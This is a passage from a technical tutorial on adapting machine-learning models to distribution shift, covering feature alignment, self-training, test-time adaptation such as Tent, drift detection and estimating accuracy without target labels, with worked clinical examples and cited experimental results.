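| MMD | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the pretrained model has not learned about the target, and that DANN can damage features that already suit the target. FinBERT's features separate financial text from shop reviews very well, and DANN penalises this separation. FinBERT's best score, 0.98, came from a method that pulled source cases with the same label together without trying to match the two settings.

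The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The financial test set has only 93 examples, so FinBERT's fall from 0.90 to 0.80 amounts to about ten of them. Each score comes from one run, except the 8B results, which average three. The methods also used the test examples, without their labels, during alignment.

The unaligned 0.6B and 8B versions did worse than tossing a coin, which would score about 0.49 on this test set. The 8B model's features did not cause its low score, because the small network scored 0.94 with them when the researchers adapted it to movie reviews first and to financial news afterwards. Some of the apparent benefit of alignment for the 0.6B model may therefore come from repairing a badly trained network, which a different training procedure might also have fixed.

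Jiao and colleagues' reweighting method likewise lost its advantage on most of the office-photo targets when the networks started from pretrained features. A team with a strong pretrained model should at least start by training on its features with source data alone, and use alignment only if it improves on the result.

### When alignment is reasonable

Alignment is most likely to work when the settings differ in something irrelevant to the outcome, such as stain colour, camera or background. It is a poor choice for concept drift. When COVID-19 weakened the link between fever and sepsis, a model trained on aligned features would still have learned the old link, because all its labels came from earlier patients.

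Each outcome should also be about as common in one setting as in the other, or the team should use class weights. The team can look for problems by comparing the aligned model's predictions with the source-only model's. If the source-only model classifies 50% of the clinic's patients as ill and the aligned model classifies 20% as ill, which is the source rate, alignment may have forced the old rate onto the new patients. The comparison does not show which model is right, since a new analyser could have caused errors in the source-only model's predictions, but it gives the team a specific difference to investigate. An outcome that is missing from one setting is a stronger warning, because alignment will push its cases towards another class.

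A team can often remove the difference more directly. If it knows that stain colours vary, it can vary the colours in its training images. If the cause is a new analyser, it can run stored samples through both machines to see which old value matches which new one. With optimal transport, it would have to guess these matches from two separate groups of patients.

When none of this is possible, the team needs some labelled cases from the target, or at least from a third setting, to compare the aligned model with one trained only on source data and decide when to stop training. Two hundred labelled target cases would usually be enough to detect a drop from 82% to 68%, like DANN's on Camelyon17, but not a two-point difference.

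## Training on the model's own predictions

Feature alignment learns only from source labels. *Self-training* also trains on the model's own predictions for the target data, called *pseudo-labels*. This can help or hurt performance. Compared with source-only training on the tumour slides in WILDS 2.0, a version of self-training called Noisy Student did better and another called FixMatch did much worse.

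### The basic procedure

1. Train a model on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to predict the outcome for each target input.
3. Keep only the confident predictions, for example those with a probability above 95%.
4. Train a new model on these cases as if the predictions were true labels, often together with the source data.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop when the predictions settle.

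The model can learn something new this way because the target inputs may form separate groups. Suppose a blood marker lies between −2 and −1 in healthy patients and between 1 and 2 in ill ones. The two groups are the same size, values are spread evenly within each, and the source model puts its boundary at 0. A new analyser then adds 1.25 to every reading. Healthy patients now lie between −0.75 and 0.25 and ill ones between 2.25 and 3.25, so the old boundary misclassifies a quarter of the healthy patients as ill.

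The team drops all cases within 0.5 of the boundary, where the model is least sure. The remaining cases labelled healthy go up to −0.5, and those labelled ill start at 2.25. A new boundary halfway between them, at 0.875, classifies every patient correctly. Another round moves the boundary to 1.25, the middle of the gap between the healthy and ill patients.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, for models that must also give similar inputs the same answer. Their main assumption, *expansion*, is that within each class, the neighbourhood of any small set of cases is at least c times as large as the set, with c above 1. If c is 3 and 10% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels, the neighbourhood of those mistakes covers at least 30% of the class. At least 20% of the class is then correctly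 labelled and lies next to a mistake, so a model that gives neighbours the same label tends to correct the mistakes. Cases from different classes must rarely be neighbours, or the correct labels of one class would spread into the other.

Wei and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, a model can find the groups without labels, but labels are needed to determine which outcome each group corresponds to. In self-training, that match comes from the source model. If every outcome is reversed in the target setting, self-training separates the groups more cleanly but still assigns each one the wrong outcome.

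### How errors become permanent

A slightly larger shift makes the procedure fail. If the analyser adds 1.75, healthy patients lie between −0.25 and 0.75, so none falls below −0.5, where the model confidently predicts "healthy". The model is confident only about the ill patients and the healthy ones above 0.5, and it labels them all "ill". A model trained on these labels calls everyone ill. Its error rate among healthy patients rises from 75% to 100%, and later rounds cannot correct this because no "healthy" labels are left.

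Concept drift causes a similar problem. In the sepsis example, the old model would have labelled many feverish COVID-19 patients as septic with high confidence, and training on those labels would have reinforced the outdated link between fever and sepsis.

A confidence threshold removes doubtful labels but keeps wrong labels that the model predicted with high confidence. It can also distort the mix of cases in the training data, because it excludes patients who are hard to classify.

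### Following a gradual change

Suppose the analyser drifts until it adds 3 to every reading, so that healthy patients lie between 1 and 2 and ill ones between 4 and 5. The old boundary at 0 calls everyone ill, and self-training on these readings cannot correct it. But if the drift adds 0.5 a month and the team refits the model each month, the boundary keeps up:

| Month | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Boundary used for pseudo-labels | Boundary after refitting |
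|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Every pseudo-label in the table is correct. Without refitting, the boundary would stay at 0 and misclassify half of the healthy patients by month 3 and all of them by month 4. The pseudo-labels would remain correct for any monthly step smaller than 1, because 1 is the distance from a refitted boundary to the nearest patient (the *margin*).

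This is *gradual self-training*, which Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed using the same margin argument. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes each step as

h_t = the model f in H that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x))

where the sum runs over the unlabelled inputs from period t, and h_{t−1} is the previous model, which supplies the pseudo-labels.

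The method requires unlabelled inputs from the intermediate periods. A hospital that logs every input already has them, but one that kept only the original training data and this month's readings cannot reconstruct how the data changed in between. Kumar and colleagues also assume that each outcome stays as common over time and that a simple rule can separate the outcomes in every period.

Each input must also change only a little per step. If the hospital instead replaces its analysers one ward at a time, the mix of readings changes gradually, but each affected reading jumps by the full 3. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by rotating a growing share of handwritten digit images by nearly 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final images alone.

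It did far better when the rotation itself increased gradually. In a second experiment, the model had to identify the sex of people in school portraits. The source photos dated from 1905 to 1935 and the target photos from 1969 to 1973.

| Unlabelled images used | Rotated digits (accuracy) | School portraits (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Intermediate and target, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
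| Intermediate and target, in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The pooled row used the intermediate images too, so most of the gain on the digits came from taking them in the right order.

The training procedure must include something that pushes the model to change. In the analyser example, the old boundary at 0 fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, and it moves only because training favours a wide margin. In a neural network, the push comes from *regularisation*, which limits how closely the model fits its training data. In a separate comparison, training without regularisation reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits. Training on the model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels also reduced accuracy, to 44.1% on the digits and 80.1% on the portraits, because a model already matches its own probabilities exactly.

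Errors can accumulate over many steps of self-training. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the model's loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They also showed that self-training can double the loss even when the data have not changed. A team that refits monthly for years should therefore check the model against a few true labels from time to time.

### Pseudo-labels under covariate shift

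Yes-or-no pseudo-labels are a problem when the team needs probabilities. For a patient with a low reading on the earlier high/low test, the source model predicts a 6% risk of illness. If all such patients get the label "healthy", a model trained on these labels learns to predict a 0% risk.

Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, keep the probabilities and use them to choose between models instead of training on them. Their method applies to a flexible family that includes logistic regression, where a penalty controls how smooth the model is. The best penalty depends on where the data lie. On a dataset of 900 raisins of two varieties, the best penalty for the target was about 100 times the best one for the source. The procedure has four steps:

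1. Split the labelled source data in half.
2. Train candidate models on one half, each with a different penalty.
3. Train a separate labeller on the other half, and use it to give each target input a probability.
4. Choose the candidate whose predictions best match these probabilities on the target inputs.

The labeller should have a very small regularisation penalty, which makes its labels noisy but keeps their systematic error low. Noise largely averages out over many target inputs, while systematic error consistently biases the choice towards the wrong candidate. In a simulation with 16,000 source cases, a labeller with a well-chosen small penalty gave an excess loss of 0.011, compared with 0.114 for a more strongly regularised one.

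The theory expresses the value of the source data as an equivalent number of labelled target cases, n_eff. If no input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, n_eff is at least n/B, where n is the number of source cases. With 10,000 source cases and B = 10, the source data are worth at least 1,000 labelled target cases. Weill and Wang prove that, given enough unlabelled target cases, their method learns about as fast as it would from n_eff labelled ones. It does not require B or the target distribution as input. The method needs fewer unlabelled cases when the shift is harder, because the shortage of relevant source labels then limits accuracy first.

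Across 100 random splits of the raisin data, selecting the model by source validation gave an average loss of 0.502, while selecting it with pseudo-labels gave 0.428. Two importance-weighting methods gave 0.469 and 0.478, and selecting with true target labels gave 0.373. The shift in this test was artificial and designed to satisfy the covariate shift assumption. The guarantees do not extend to concept drift, where the labeller would still assign label probabilities based on the old relationship between inputs and labels.

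### Moving-average teachers

Large neural networks usually update their pseudo-labels throughout training, because labels fixed at the start preserve the source model's first mistakes. But a network that labels its own training data at every step can change its labels after one unusual batch. Many methods therefore keep two copies. The *student* trains on the pseudo-labels, and the *teacher*, which produces them, is a running average of past students:

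teacher weights = α × old teacher weights + (1 − α) × student weights

With α = 0.999, each step moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way towards the student, so one bad batch hardly affects the labels. But an error that the student repeats for thousands of steps still reaches the teacher.

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) tested a modern method of this kind on driving scenes. The method gives target images less weight when the teacher is confident about fewer of their pixels. It also hides parts of each image and trains the student to predict the labels the teacher produced from the whole image. A penalty keeps the student's features close to those of the original pretrained network, DINOv2, a *vision foundation model* that learned general features from a large and varied collection of images.

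The task was to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the true labels assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the average over all classes. If the model correctly labels 80 of 90 road pixels and wrongly labels 10 others as road, its score for road is 80/100, or 80%.

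The target was Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes. Englert and colleagues compared adaptation with simply fine-tuning the foundation model on labelled source images:

| Labelled source images | Source-only fine-tuning | With adaptation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
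| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Better source data removed most of the need for adaptation. Fine-tuning on source data alone, using three varied sets of real images, came close to the score of about 85 points that a model reached with all the Cityscapes labels. With one synthetic dataset, a single round of plain pseudo-labelling scored 73.6 points, much worse than the teacher method.

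Adaptation protected against a poor choice of source data. When Englert and colleagues swapped one of the three synthetic datasets for another, the score for source-only fine-tuning fell from 79.7 to 75.9 points, while the score for adaptation fell only from 81.5 to 80.8. Without target labels, a team would struggle to know in advance which synthetic data was better. Adding more unlabelled target images made little difference.

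The researchers then labelled 186 target images, one sixteenth of the total. Starting from the three synthetic datasets, these labels raised source-only fine-tuning from 79.7 to 83.0 points, a larger gain than adaptation had given without labels. Combining the 186 labels with adaptation gave 85.1 points, the same as using every label. Starting from the three real datasets, the combination also matched full labelling, at 84.7 points. Source-only fine-tuning with the 186 labels came close, at 83.5.

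### Adapting while the model is in use

The methods so far train on a stored set of target inputs before the new model goes into service. *Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model on the inputs it is currently receiving, usually in small batches.

The simplest version changes only the network's *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each feature:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. A deployed network normally uses the μ and σ of the source data. Suppose a feature that measures brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the source data, but a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 with a new camera. An image with a value of 70 is bright for this camera, but normalizing it with the source statistics gives −1.5, far below average. Recomputing μ and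 σ from the current batch gives +1. This is a simple kind of feature alignment, and it takes almost no computation.

*Tent*, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjusts γ and β. It recomputes the statistics for each batch, makes its predictions, and then takes one training step that reduces their average entropy:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50% and 0.06 when one has 99%, so Tent makes the model more confident. The adjusted parameters take effect from the next batch and make up less than 1% of the network. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were more often correct, and because image damage such as noise or blur raised both entropy and error.

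On small photos with the most severe damage, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with Tent. Recomputing the statistics therefore accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points of improvement.

### Collapse, unusual batches and resetting

A model's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong. A model that predicts with 100% confidence that every patient is ill has an entropy of zero, as a perfect model would. For a single input, the easiest way to reduce entropy is to put all the probability on the class that already has the highest probability. Tent makes this harder by adjusting parameters that all inputs in a batch share, but the model can still *collapse* and predict one class for every input, especially when the training steps are large.

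Recomputing the statistics also works poorly when a batch contains mostly one class. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in ill ones. In a balanced batch the mean is 2, and a typical ill patient is 2 above it. If the whole batch comes from a ward where everyone is ill, the mean is 4 and the same patient is no longer above it. Small batches make the statistics noisier. The standard error of a feature's mean is half the feature's standard deviation with 4 inputs and one eighth with 64.

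In a long stream, each update starts from the last one, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. Several methods try to limit the damage:

- EATA skips inputs with high entropy, because, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains, its developers found that adapting to them can reduce accuracy. It also skips inputs that resemble earlier ones.
- SAR looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). It restores the model if the loss suddenly collapses.
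- CoTTA uses a moving-average teacher and returns a random selection of parameters to their source values at every step.

A team can also reset the whole model on a schedule. A nightly reset limits the effects of a collapse to one day, but the model loses anything useful it learned and has to adapt again each morning.

### Gains and losses by condition

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) looked for cases where adaptation does harm. They used CIFAR-10-C, a test set of small photos damaged in 15 ways at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions with 10,000 images each.

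| Severity | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points across all conditions, while recomputing statistics improved it by 12.2. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%.

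Tent reduced accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and recomputing the statistics reduced it in 7. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent on slightly brightened images. For this kind of damage, adaptation can improve accuracy a lot with little risk, but a team has no reason to use it if its model is still accurate.

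The researchers' version of EATA performed almost the same as recomputed statistics, with an average difference of 0.09 points. Its filters apparently rejected so many images that the model adapted little further. Safeguards against harmful updates can therefore also block useful ones.

Tent's accuracy was 85.1% with batches of 128 images, slightly higher than with 32 (83.8%) or 512 (84.8%). Tent also showed no sign of collapse over 256 batches of changing damage without a reset. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second. But 256 batches is a short stream, about four hours at one batch a minute, and Guha Majumdar and Saha did not test batches dominated by one class.

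### Time limits

Adaptation also takes time, which most comparisons leave out. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured the effect of this delay for nine methods on larger photos with 15 kinds of damage. Their 16 scenarios included fixed deadlines, users who lose patience, and a limit on total computation.

With unlimited time, a method called CMF was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage. Under time limits, it lost 211 of 240 comparisons, and in 79 of them it did worse than no adaptation. The table shows results for the strictest deadline, where a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds. A system misses batches that arrive while it is busy, and the last column counts every missed image as an error.

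| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 41 ms | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97 ms | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160 ms | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195 ms | 21% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Tent spent 41 milliseconds on its predictions and the other 56 on the training step that followed, so the delay does no harm if the next batch arrives after that step finishes. When batches came four times more slowly, the methods ranked almost the same as with unlimited time. The delay therefore matters for a system that watches dozens of cameras, but not for a laboratory that processes samples once an hour.

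Sreeram and colleagues found a more surprising failure when they allowed one second of extra computing and then froze the model. The methods that use training steps ran out of time within about 20 of 781 batches. After freezing, all but one fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The frozen models relied on running averages of the normalisation statistics, which were inaccurate because they came from too few batches. The exception had kept the source statistics and stayed at 32%. A team that may have to stop adaptation early should test the frozen model before relying on it, or return to the original one.

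### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Accuracy can collapse without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes are missing. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm that estimates a lower limit on the error rate since deployment. It goes off when that limit exceeds the source error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

The monitor marks a prediction as doubtful if the model's uncertainty (1 minus its highest class probability) is above a threshold. For a simple error rate, the lower limit is essentially

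share of target predictions marked doubtful − share of source predictions marked doubtful but correct

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of source cases, and 6% of its source predictions are doubtful but correct. If 30% of its predictions at the clinic are doubtful, the estimated error rate there is at least 24%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 15%, so the alarm goes off. The full method also accounts for sampling error and the team's repeated checks of the result.

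Entropy minimisation makes a model more confident whether or not it is right, so a fixed threshold would soon stop working. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled source cases. A hospital that adapts a purchased model without source data would still need labelled source cases from the vendor to run this monitor.

The formula is valid only if the share of predictions that are doubtful but correct rises from source to target by no more than the share of target cases where the monitor misses an error. Suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points of doubtful predictions at the clinic are correct, and that the monitor misses errors in another 2% of cases. The true error rate is then 12%, and the alarm is false. Checking this condition requires target labels.

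The condition held in nearly all of the experiments, which covered damaged photos, school portraits and satellite images. On severely damaged photos, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method. It did not go off on undamaged photos, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained acceptable. The monitor also detected the collapse when the researchers made Tent fail by using very large training steps.

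For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance from each input's features to the nearest class centre worked better. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If an illness changes so that the model is confidently wrong, few predictions will be uncertain and the alarm may never go off.

### Adapting without source data

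Tent needs only the trained network and the current inputs. A hospital can use it on a purchased model if the vendor provides the network's parameters, but not if the vendor's server only returns predictions, because Tent has to calculate how each parameter affects the entropy.

Tent doesn't use the source data, so it relies on the model's predictions being good enough to improve. When Wang and colleagues adapted a model from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent reduced its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they adapted a model from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that also trained on the source data reduced it to 38.7%. Tent also assumes that each batch contains a fairly normal mix of outcomes, because it recomputes statistics from the batch.

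*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (Sahoo, Shanmugam and Guttag, 2020) describes a method that corrects the images and leaves the classifier unchanged. A small network adjusts each image's brightness, contrast and rotation to make the classifier more confident. On dark or low-contrast photos, this method did better than fine-tuning the whole classifier on fewer than 1,000 labelled target images.

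The method relies on the team knowing how the new images differ and being able to reverse the difference. Darkening an overexposed photo does not bring back the lost colours, and the method helped less on such images. The corrections must also leave the right answer unchanged, since a network allowed unlimited rotation could turn a badly written 6 into a convincing 9.

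## Detecting drift and judging models without target labels

Without target labels, a team can't directly see whether adaptation has helped or harmed a model. It has to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the data have changed, how accurate the model still is, and which of several adapted models is best. Unlabelled data alone can show only whether the inputs have changed. Estimating or comparing accuracy also requires an assumption about why the inputs changed.

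### Tests for a change in the inputs

The simplest tests compare one feature at a time. For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the value v at which the old and new data differ most in the share of cases at or below v:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

If 40% of the old patients and 25% of the new ones have a blood value of 5 or less, D is at least 15 percentage points. With 200 patients in each group, chance produces a D above about 13.6 points only 5% of the time, so this D is large enough to raise an alarm. For a yes-or-no feature, the team can directly compare the shares of yes values in the old and new data. At the clinic, 50 high readings among 100 patients is 3.9 standard errors above the old share of 32%.

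Testing many features for drift produces false alarms. If a team tests 400 independent features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get 20 false alarms on average when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% threshold by 400 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

Single-feature tests also miss changes in how features occur together. In the earlier example, each of the two markers keeps its distribution and only their combinations change, so no test on one marker can detect the shift. A classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones can detect it if the classifier is flexible enough to compare the two markers.

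To use such a classifier as a test, the team trains it on half of the inputs and checks whether it beats guessing on the other half. At the clinic, the best such classifier is right 59% of the time, as the earlier divergence calculation showed. With 100 held-out readings from each setting, that is about 2.5 standard errors above 50%. A doctor can also examine the cases that the classifier most confidently identifies as new.

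A third kind of test compares the deployed model's outputs on old and new inputs. The outputs reduce an image with thousands of pixels to a few class probabilities. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detection methods on several image datasets with artificial changes to the inputs and the outcome rates. Statistical tests that used a pretrained classifier to simplify the inputs detected shifts best. Classifiers that separate old from new inputs were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

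### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

With enough data, a test detects changes too small to matter. If the share of high readings rises from 32% to 32.5%, a sample of 100,000 readings is enough to raise an alarm, although the model's accuracy hardly changes. Large changes can also be harmless if they affect features that the model barely uses. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on the inputs don't measure the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. In the card-payment data that Dasari examined, for example, many features had shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy.

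In an example using their music-streaming model, Leest and colleagues introduced several data faults over twelve weeks. In week 6, a failed link to the table of user profiles affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have improved accuracy only slightly. A change in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more.

A drift test that raises no alarm can be just as misleading. Suppose one illness becomes rarer while another, which the model was never meant to detect, produces the same high readings. The clinic still sees 320 high readings per 1,000 patients, but the number of these patients with the original illness falls from 160 to 100. If nothing changes among patients with low readings, the accuracy of the rule "ill if high" falls from 80% to 74%. No test on the readings or the model's outputs can detect this drop, because neither has changed.

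A test can also find no significant drift just because the sample is small. With 20 readings, a rise from 32% to 50% is only 1.7 standard errors, so a standard test would often miss it. A team should therefore work out in advance how large a change its test could detect.

### Tests aimed at harmful shift

Some recent tests are designed to raise an alarm only when accuracy is at risk. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) does this with *model disagreement*. In general, this means finding other models that fit the source data about as well as the deployed one and checking how often they disagree with it on new inputs. An unusual input may not make the prediction doubtful if the models all agree on it, but if they disagree much more than they did on source data, the source labels no longer determine the right prediction. The paper's method, D3M, provably detects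 a harmful shift from a limited sample, under assumptions about how the data changed.

In the two-marker example, the rules "ill if B is high" and "ill if A is low" give the same answer for every source patient and opposite answers for every target patient. A disagreement test would raise an alarm, while a test on the model's outputs would not, because each rule still classifies the same share of patients as ill. But the alarm would go off even if the team had deployed the correct rule, so it shows only that the model could be wrong, which is a good reason to obtain some labels.

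*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's average loss above its level under normal conditions. Its test limits the chance of a false alarm and is designed to detect a real problem quickly. A rise in loss is a better target than a change in the inputs, and the alarm that Schirmer and colleagues built for test-time adaptation has a similar target.

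### Four ways to estimate accuracy

At the clinic, the rule "ill if high" was 80% accurate on source data. Now that half of the readings are high, its accuracy is 72% under covariate shift and 80% under label shift. Under concept drift, its accuracy could be almost anything. In the earlier case with a new analyser, it is 62%.

*Weighted source accuracy* counts correct answers on labelled source cases, using the importance weights:

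estimate = Σ w(x_i) c_i / Σ w(x_i)

where c_i is 1 if the model is right about source case i and 0 otherwise. With weights for the readings, the estimate is 72%. With weights for the outcomes it is 80%. Each is correct if the matching assumption holds and the source data cover the target cases.

*Average confidence* needs only the model's probabilities:

estimate = (1/m) Σ q_j

where q_j is the highest class probability for target input j, and m is the number of target inputs. The clinic's model is 50% confident about patients with high readings and 94% confident about the rest, so the average is 72%. This is right if the probabilities are still correct in the target setting. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a common correction, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the amount by which the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on source data.

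Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed *average thresholded confidence*. The team chooses a threshold t so that the share of source predictions with confidence above t equals the source accuracy. Then

estimate = share of target inputs with q_j > t

If a model is 80% accurate on source data and 80% of its source predictions have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 65% of its target predictions exceed that threshold, its estimated target accuracy is 65%.

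The estimate minus the true accuracy equals the share of predictions that are wrong but above the threshold, minus the share that are right but below it. The threshold makes these shares equal on source data, and the method assumes they stay equal on target data. If 10% of target predictions are wrong but above the threshold and 5% are right but below it, the estimate is 5 percentage points too high.

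*Agreement* uses a second model, usually the same network trained again from different random starting values:

estimate = 1 − share of target inputs on which the two models disagree

This estimate assumes that two models disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. The assumption fails when the models make the same mistakes. For example, two copies of the clinic's rule never disagree, so their estimated accuracy is 100% even if the rule is often wrong.

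Garg and colleagues found that thresholded confidence was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared all four approaches again, using image models at various stages of training. The last column of the table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates.

| Method | Estimated accuracy at the clinic | Average gap on image tests |
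|---|---|---|
| Weighted source accuracy (by reading) | 72% | 13.8 points |
| Average confidence | 72% | 12.3 points |
| Thresholded confidence | 50% | 8.5 points |
| Agreement | 100% | 14.9 points |

Thresholded confidence was the best of the four on average, but it does badly at the clinic because the model has only two confidence levels and no threshold selects 80% of source predictions. The nearest choice selects the 68% with low readings, and 50% of predictions at the clinic have low readings.

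The same comparison introduced a method called FRAP, which combines the deployed model's probabilities with those of a large pretrained image model, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then measures how well the deployed model agrees with the result. This reduced the average gap to 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for a method based on optimal transport. Replacing the pretrained model's answers with random ones gave 8.1 points, which still beats thresholded confidence, so the pretrained model's knowledge explains only part of the improvement. The best method on average can also be a poor choice for a particular problem. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points, while plain average confidence was off by 2.0.

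### Correcting each class separately

A single correction for overconfidence can fail when the mix of predictions changes. Suppose the clinic's model is 70% confident that patients with high readings are ill, although only half of them are, and its confidence about low readings is correct. On source data, its average confidence is 86.4% and its accuracy is 80%, so the correction is 6.4 points. At the clinic, its average confidence is 82%, and subtracting 6.4 points gives an estimated accuracy of about 76%. Under covariate shift, the true accuracy is 72%. Subtracting 20 points from the model's confidence for high readings and nothing for low readings gives the correct estimate.

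*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool built around such class-by-class corrections. Across three classification problems and 197 shifts, separate thresholds for each class reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points. Rescaling the model's probabilities for each class as well reduced it to 2.9 points. The corrections improved estimates of the F1 score more, reducing the average error across methods from 21 to 14 points.

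The full tool averages several confidence measures. Across 6,572 test settings, including scans from hospitals and scanners new to the model, it reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that involve outlining organs and lesions.

Separate corrections also reduced the error caused by changes in outcome rates, but did not remove it. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes from training, the average error of the estimates fell from 27 points to 22, which is still too large to base a decision on.

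### Matching the features that matter

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, improved weighted source accuracy for tables of data such as loan or census records. Full importance weights are hard to estimate, so their method matches only selected statistics. It divides each feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten ranges. It then finds the weights closest to equal for which every range contains the same share of cases as in the target data. Each source case gets the weight

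weight of case i = exp(ξ · Φ(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(ξ · Φ(x_j))

where Φ(x) records which ranges the case falls in, and ξ is the list of numbers that makes the shares match.

Matching only averages would miss differences in the shape of a distribution, as CORAL can. The ranges capture many of them.

The researchers tested the method on census data, moving an income model between US states and years. For shifts that raised the model's error by 24 to 34 points, the method's error estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16 to 19 for three other weighting methods. It recognised 98% of harmful shifts, while the best alternative recognised 84%. Every shift in this test was harmful, so the test could not measure how often the methods give false alarms.

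A separate test used 292 artificial covariate shifts, some of them harmless. The new method detected 77% of the harmful shifts and gave false alarms on 6% of the harmless ones. A method using weights from a classifier that separates old from new inputs detected 76% and gave false alarms on 17%.

For the clinic's single high/low reading, this method gives the same weights as counting, so it gives the same 72%. Amoukou and colleagues state its limit in terms of the joint error λ, which is large when no model works well in both settings. In that case, no reweighting method, including theirs, can give a reliable estimate.

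### When the population and the records both change

A team can estimate accuracy better if it knows how the data changed. For example, it can run the model on source data altered to imitate the new analyser, as in the earlier simulation. Out of 1,000 patients, the model classifies 160 ill and 460 healthy ones correctly, so the estimated accuracy is 62%, which is the true figure.

Leest and colleagues extend this approach to cases where the population has changed as well. Their procedure has four steps:

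1. Use the system's own logs to identify faults, such as a missing age in 60% of records.
2. Reproduce those faults in old cases with known outcomes.
3. Weight these cases to match the new population, using only features that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the result and measure its accuracy.

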